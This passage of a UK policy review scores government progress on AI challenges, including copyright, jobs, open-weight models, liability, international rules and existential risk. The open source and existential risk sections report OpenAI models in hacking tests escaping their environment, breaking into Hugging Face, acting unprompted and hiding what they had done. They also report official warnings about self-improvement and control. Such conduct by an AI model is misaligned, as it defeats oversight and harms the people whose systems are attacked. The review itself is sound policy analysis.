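Burnham's government followed with an AI package in the Budget of 28 October 2026. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, valued the package at more than £700 million, but the security measures she lists, including money for the AI Security Institute, add up to about £480 million. To support growth, the government added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also promised investment in chip design in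 Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester. These are sensible ways to support an industry, but they are small next to the cost of compute. The extra money for the fund would pay for about a quarter of Isambard-AI.

Governments also partly met the compute challenge, and they did more about it than about data. University groups can now do work on Isambard-AI that they could not have done in Britain in 2023. But the few companies able to develop the most powerful AI are further ahead than they were then.

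### Copyright

Training an AI model on books, pictures or songs usually means copying them, and copyright law generally requires permission to copy. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of this material. Since 2014, UK law has let people who have lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining without the owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed extending this exception to mining for any purpose, including commercial AI. It withdrew the proposal in February 2023 after the creative industries objected.

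Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, head of the trade body UK Music, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission. He said developers were feeding music into AI to make supposedly new works they could sell, and he had no evidence of any company approaching his industry for a licence. Creators also fear having to compete with products made from their own work.

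Developers reply that a model learns general patterns and does not store the works it was trained on, and that they cannot realistically ask millions of owners for permission. They also warn that a strict British rule would drive training to countries with looser ones. This warning is the hardest for creators to answer, because British copyright law does not govern copying done abroad. The Library and Archives Copyright Alliance told the committee that withdrawing the wider exception would stop the UK from making the most of AI in its economy and research.

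Ministers first hoped that AI developers and copyright holders would agree on a voluntary code. The Intellectual Property Office, the government's copyright agency, brought them together in 2023 to write one, but the effort had failed by February 2024. Ministers had said they might legislate in that case. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee observed in its final report that developers could go on using copyrighted work without paying while negotiations were stalled. It wanted the government to impose a solution if the parties could not agree, and expected any solution to include payment for past infringements, licences for future use and probably a new authority to run the system.

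Starmer's government took a different approach in a consultation that opened in December 2024. Its preferred option would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, and would make them more open about what they had used. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases and 3% supported the government's preferred option. Creators had campaigned hard, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they show that few respondents on either side wanted the compromise.

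Meanwhile, Kidron, who is also a film director, led the House of Lords in amending the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so that developers would have to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons kept removing the requirement and the Lords kept voting for new versions of it, until peers gave way in June 2025. They won only a duty on ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

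In that report, published in March 2026, the government gave up its preference for the opt-out, having withdrawn another exception three years earlier. It did not choose a different option because it wanted more evidence before changing the law, and it seems not to have chosen one by early December 2026. Ministers also plan a marketplace for licensing the digitised collections of museums and other public bodies. This could help companies that are willing to pay, but it would not stop others from using work without permission.

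The courts have not settled whether training AI models on copyrighted work is lawful. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the British company Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its central claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy which Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point, over early versions that had generated images with its watermarks. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy argument.

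So the case did not decide whether training a commercial model in Britain without a licence is unlawful. But the High Court's reading of the law allows a developer that trains a model abroad to offer it in Britain without infringing copyright. This weakens developers' claim that they need a new exception, at least for models they train abroad.

Copyright is the first of the twelve challenges to score "not met". The committee said that policy must establish creators' rights and that someone must enforce them. The government had a policy for fifteen months but now has none on the central question of permission. It has not legislated or set up the authority the committee expected, and creators have no better means of enforcing their rights than they had in 2023. Keeping the existing law could be a respectable policy if ministers said they meant to keep it, but they have presented it as a pause.

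### Jobs

The employment challenge is for policymakers to "anticipate and manage" the disruption AI brings to work. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as the industrial revolution's. He wanted the government to work out which jobs AI would hit hardest and how to retrain the people in them. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK expected AI to help workers rather than replace them. Paul Fleming of the actors' union Equity saw some jobs disappearing but also new kinds of work for his members. In its final report, the committee asked for a review of AI's consequences for skills and employment, modelled on the 2017 Taylor review of working practices, which had led to changes in the law. It also asked how workers at risk of automation would be able to change careers.

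No government seems to have commissioned such a review. In January 2026 Starmer's ministers set up an AI and Future of Work Unit, which soon grew into the AI Economics Institute. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist whose work the committee cited in 2024. The institute published its first major analysis in June 2026, using data from private companies to track AI's effect on jobs almost as it happens. When Justin Madders, a Labour MP, asked in July how many people worked there, Narayan could not give a figure and said recruitment was under way.

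In October, the Treasury promised a further £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. A written answer of 30 November, UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), mentioned an additional £23 million for the institute, which may be the same money totalled over several years. The institute will study how AI affects pay, productivity and employment in different regions and generations. This is a serious attempt to anticipate the disruption, but it started almost two years after the committee asked for one.

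The Treasury, according to Koopman, cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade. The ministers who appeared before the Business and Trade Committee in July were much less definite about jobs. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, said the evidence that AI was reducing employment was inconclusive. Narayan said the national figures showed "no signs of net job loss" and no systematic pattern by age, sex or region.

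But he did not think people were foolish to worry. He said AI companies had taken about 180 days to add a billion dollars of revenue in 2023 and now took less than two. Studies of the tasks AI could do suggest the most exposed jobs are well paid, office-based and often held by women. These studies measure what AI might be able to do in a job. An employer may have good reasons not to use it, or may use it to get more from the same staff. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, had told the committee in April that change, including in jobs, was slower than the technology companies claimed.

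Unemployment reached 5.2% in the last three months of 2025, the highest rate for almost five years, and about 16% among people aged 16 to 24. This rise does not by itself show that AI was responsible, because employers also faced other pressures. Higher national insurance contributions and a higher minimum wage had made young and low-paid workers more expensive to hire since April 2025, and high interest rates had held back investment.

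Comparing companies facing the same economy is a better way to isolate AI's effect. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London did this in 2025 and found that, after ChatGPT came out, firms whose staff did work that was well suited to AI cut employment by about 4.5% relative to less exposed firms. Junior posts fell by more, at 5.8%. All employers faced the tax rise, so it cannot easily explain the difference. But many of the exposed firms are in technology and professional services, which hired heavily during the pandemic and might have shrunk anyway. The study is consistent with Narayan's statement about net losses, because workers may have found jobs elsewhere. It fits less well with his claim that there was no pattern by age, because junior staff tend to be young.

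The government is managing the disruption mainly through training. It wants to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and offers free courses to every adult. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs that if the training made each of those workers 1% more productive, it would add about £7.5 billion to the economy. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody yet knows whether a short course has that effect. Byrne said that Skills England, the government's skills body, had told the committee that what was needed was not yet in place.

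In August 2026 the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked what ministers were doing to reduce the risk of AI displacing workers. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed the institute, the free courses, AI training for more than 400,000 young people, and planned apprenticeships and work placements. These may help people keep a job or get a first one. None is designed for a 50-year-old bookkeeper who has lost her job, although she could still apply to general retraining schemes. In July Dearden also opened a consultation on employers' use of technology to monitor staff, with options ranging from guidance to regulation, but it concerns the treatment of people still in work.

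The government has partly met the employment challenge. It has a policy, a research institute and a large training programme. Narayan's evidence of no net job loss is reassuring but limited, because the third test is whether the disruption has become easier to manage. More jobs are exposed to AI than in 2023, and ministers have still not specifically answered the committee's question about how people who lose those jobs will change careers.

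## Open release, liability, international rules and existential risk

Liability for harm caused by AI is the only one of the last four challenges that Parliament could settle by itself. The other three depend on companies and governments abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction.

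### Open source

In 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee weighed the case for publishing AI code against the case for keeping it private, which would make it easier to regulate. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, wanted health authorities to encourage open platforms that others could inspect and test. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes free licences, wanted many people, not only a few companies, to be able to develop AI. Against publication, the committee quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected that it would one day be quite easy to do great harm with AI models.

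The argument has since moved from code to weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the code is of little use without them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, retrain it and often remove its safeguards. Khawam (2026) wrote in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. They cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

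Hedlin (2026) says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. He cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that is right, a safeguard that covers only closed models delays the spread of a dangerous hacking ability by about half a year.

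The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the best case against singling out open models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were closed, so the incident shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. But OpenAI could change its procedures afterwards, which nobody can do for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

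In its 2024 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the real question was whether the market was diverse and competitive enough, not whether models were "open" or "closed". The market has improved by that standard, because British firms can now build on cheap Chinese models instead of renting American ones. The committee's advice did not address the risk of a release that nobody can undo.

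No UK law sets out when a developer may publish a model's weights or requires tests beforehand. The closest provision is a narrow offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covering AI models made to generate images of child abuse. The act also lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power as of October 2026 (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). A British ban on releasing weights could bind British developers and hosting companies, but it would not stop anyone from downloading weights from a foreign website.

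The open source challenge is partly met, by a small margin. Sunak's government acknowledged the benefits and risks of open release in February 2024, and the AI Security Institute tracks what open-weight models can do. But harms have become harder to regulate as models have become more capable.

### Liability

The developer of an AI model, the provider that sells a product based on it, and the user of that product may share the blame for harm it causes. For example, an employer whose recruitment software unfairly rejects women may have bought it from a British provider that built it on an American developer's model. A rejected applicant probably knows only about the employer.

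The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard in 2023 that AI supply chains were becoming longer and more international. The Trades Union Congress said this made it hard to establish who was responsible for discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, providers and users alike. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also favoured spreading responsibility, according to where harm was most likely to arise and what each company could practically do. Under that approach, companies would dispute in court what each of them could practically have done.

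Existing law does not settle who is liable when AI causes harm. A victim who sues for negligence must prove that a particular party failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody can explain the model's output. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers disagree about whether software supplied on its own counts as a product.

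In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee advised government and regulators not to leave liability to the courts. A House of Lords committee had asked for a legal review that February, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The Commission warned of "liability gaps", where AI causes harm and nobody is legally responsible, and raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. The paper made no recommendations, but later that year the Commission added product liability to its programme of work.

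The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that liability was still uncertain. It said that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but often have less money and less chance of spotting a fault. Rijo reported that the committee wanted developers to have duties of due diligence. Such duties answer much of the fair objection that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, because they require reasonable checks and do not make developers pay for everything that goes wrong.

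Parliament has shown with self-driving cars that it can assign responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company that puts a self-driving car forward for authorisation is responsible for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat does not commit an offence if the car speeds while driving itself, but must still insure it and take over when it signals them to. Under an earlier act, the insurer pays an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

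This is a good model for other machines with one well-defined job, but it would be hard to copy for a chatbot. Cars already had compulsory insurance and an approval system, and the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had spent more than three years designing the scheme. Even so, ministers planned to bring the act fully into force only in the second half of 2027. The EU has also found general rules difficult. It dropped a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, though its new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software.

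Parliament has met the committee's liability challenge for self-driving cars, but the question is as open as it was in 2023 for almost everything else, so the challenge is partly met overall.

### International coordination

In 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Sunak to invite as wide a range of countries as possible to his planned summit on AI safety. It also asked for a separate forum in which liberal democracies would protect one another from states and others who would use AI against them.

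Sunak largely granted the first request. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, but most of the world's countries were absent. The committee had also wanted the discussion to be based on its twelve challenges, but ministers kept mainly to frontier AI. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, which the UK co-hosted, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

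The UK then stepped back from the process it had started. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed the main agreement, a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the UK and the United States refused. Starmer's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The criticism was reasonable, since the declaration contained little about dangerous capabilities. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused more on economic development and access to AI.

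The closest match to the democratic forum is a network of national AI institutes, which began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The members compare test methods and run joint tests, which is useful scientific work but does not protect any country against a hostile state. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, and the UK became its coordinator.

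By 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had lowered its ambitions, and thought that a global governance regime might be neither realistic nor desirable. Burnham is more ambitious. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the Manchester Compact, the agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
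- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other governments. The G20 includes China and Russia, so it cannot be the forum of democracies the committee called for, but an agreement on frontier AI without China would leave out the main source of open-weight models. The timetable is a bigger weakness. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

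The committee also said that other jurisdictions' rules might become the default if the UK did not act quickly. One group of witnesses named the EU and the United States as the likely standard-setters.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, including British companies. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Most of the big American developers signed the EU's code of practice on how to comply, though Meta refused. But the EU has postponed the act's main rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so US states have taken the lead. Since January 2026 California has required large developers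 to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

The forecast was about half right. Other jurisdictions' laws already bind the companies whose models British people use, and in the second guardrail Burnham asks the world for something that California already requires. But no single set of rules has become the default, because the EU has delayed its own and the American ones vary by state. The due regard duty would not have made much difference, because it would have given other countries little to copy.

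British governments have partly met the international challenge. They have had a policy for most of the period and have put real effort into summits and institutes, but countries are still writing their binding rules separately.

### Existential risk

The committee treated this challenge as a matter of national security, and its evidence in 2023 ranged widely. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, had written that a "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange of Cambridge described more specific dangers, such as new biological weapons and the undermining of nuclear deterrence. Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, compared the race for powerful AI to a race for a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone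 if pressed. He said nobody would race for it if everyone understood what it did.

Others thought the danger was remote or the subject a distraction. Ministers had called existential risk "high impact but low probability" in their white paper. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, said that talk of human-level AI took "the oxygen out of the room" for other discussion, and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven suggested that the fears may be no more than bad science fiction. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called the wider fears exaggerated, according to Burges Salmon, but it also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on companies' promises. Three months later the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee advised policymakers to concentrate on the present but not to ignore existential risk.

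The sceptics have been right that nobody has shown AI will destroy humanity. Pineau's worry about attention also fits the British record quite well, since ministers built a world-class institute for frontier AI while police went on using a biased face-matching tool. But those who wanted preparations were right too, because safety testing is worthwhile even without certainty about extinction. It can also show whether a model could help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon.

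#### The institute

Sunak's government promised the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the October 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million in the previous spending review, but that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

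The institute has no legal power to require access to a model. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let it test new models before release, but Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 it had been unable to get access to some of them. Clark's committee wanted the next government to name any developer that refused and publish its reasons. No government seems to have done so. The campaign group ControlAI noted that Starmer's ministers had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but it is still a research organisation inside a government department. It does not seem to want to be a regulator either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the AI Security Institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

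This weak position could even help, because companies may share more with researchers who cannot punish them, but it is a problem when a company does not want to share.

#### Paragraph 16 and the letter

In paragraph 16 of its 2023 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said AI should not be seen as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It compared AI to other technologies, where people instruct a tool and use what it produces.

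On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They did not know whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without any human involvement, which they called recursive self-improvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. Faisal quoted their view that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

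Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. He said that recursive self-improvement seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months, and credited Sunak with founding the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript). He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

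The best outside evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the American developer Anthropic. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research explained most of the increase. This falls well short of AI improving itself without people, but goes well beyond the committee's description of AI as a tool.

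Few people can check the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Byrne asked for the full version. White replied on 4 December that the company could not provide it, because the details could help other developers move faster (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne wrote back the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

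Paragraph 16 was a fair description of ChatGPT in August 2023, and nothing in the letter or METR's findings suggests that AI is sentient. The rest of the paragraph is now out of date. AI now contributes to its own improvement. According to Rough, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face took consequential steps nobody had told them to take, then tried to hide what they had done.

#### The ten gaps

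The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety in November 2026:

1. no definition of the harms and risks that society will accept
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over how companies train, contain and use models before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
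6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The eighth gap belongs mainly to the open source challenge and the ninth to liability. The other eight fall mainly under the existential challenge, which the committee's predecessor had put last and advised policymakers not to make their main focus. The committee was studying frontier AI, so its list leaves out subjects such as copyright. The government's planned clause in the cyber security bill could partly fill the second and sixth gaps.

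UK governments have partly met the existential risk challenge. Ministers have a policy and an institute that is one of the strongest AI testing bodies of any government. But the institute can't stop a danger it reports, and its directors now think the danger may be growing faster than the means of controlling it.
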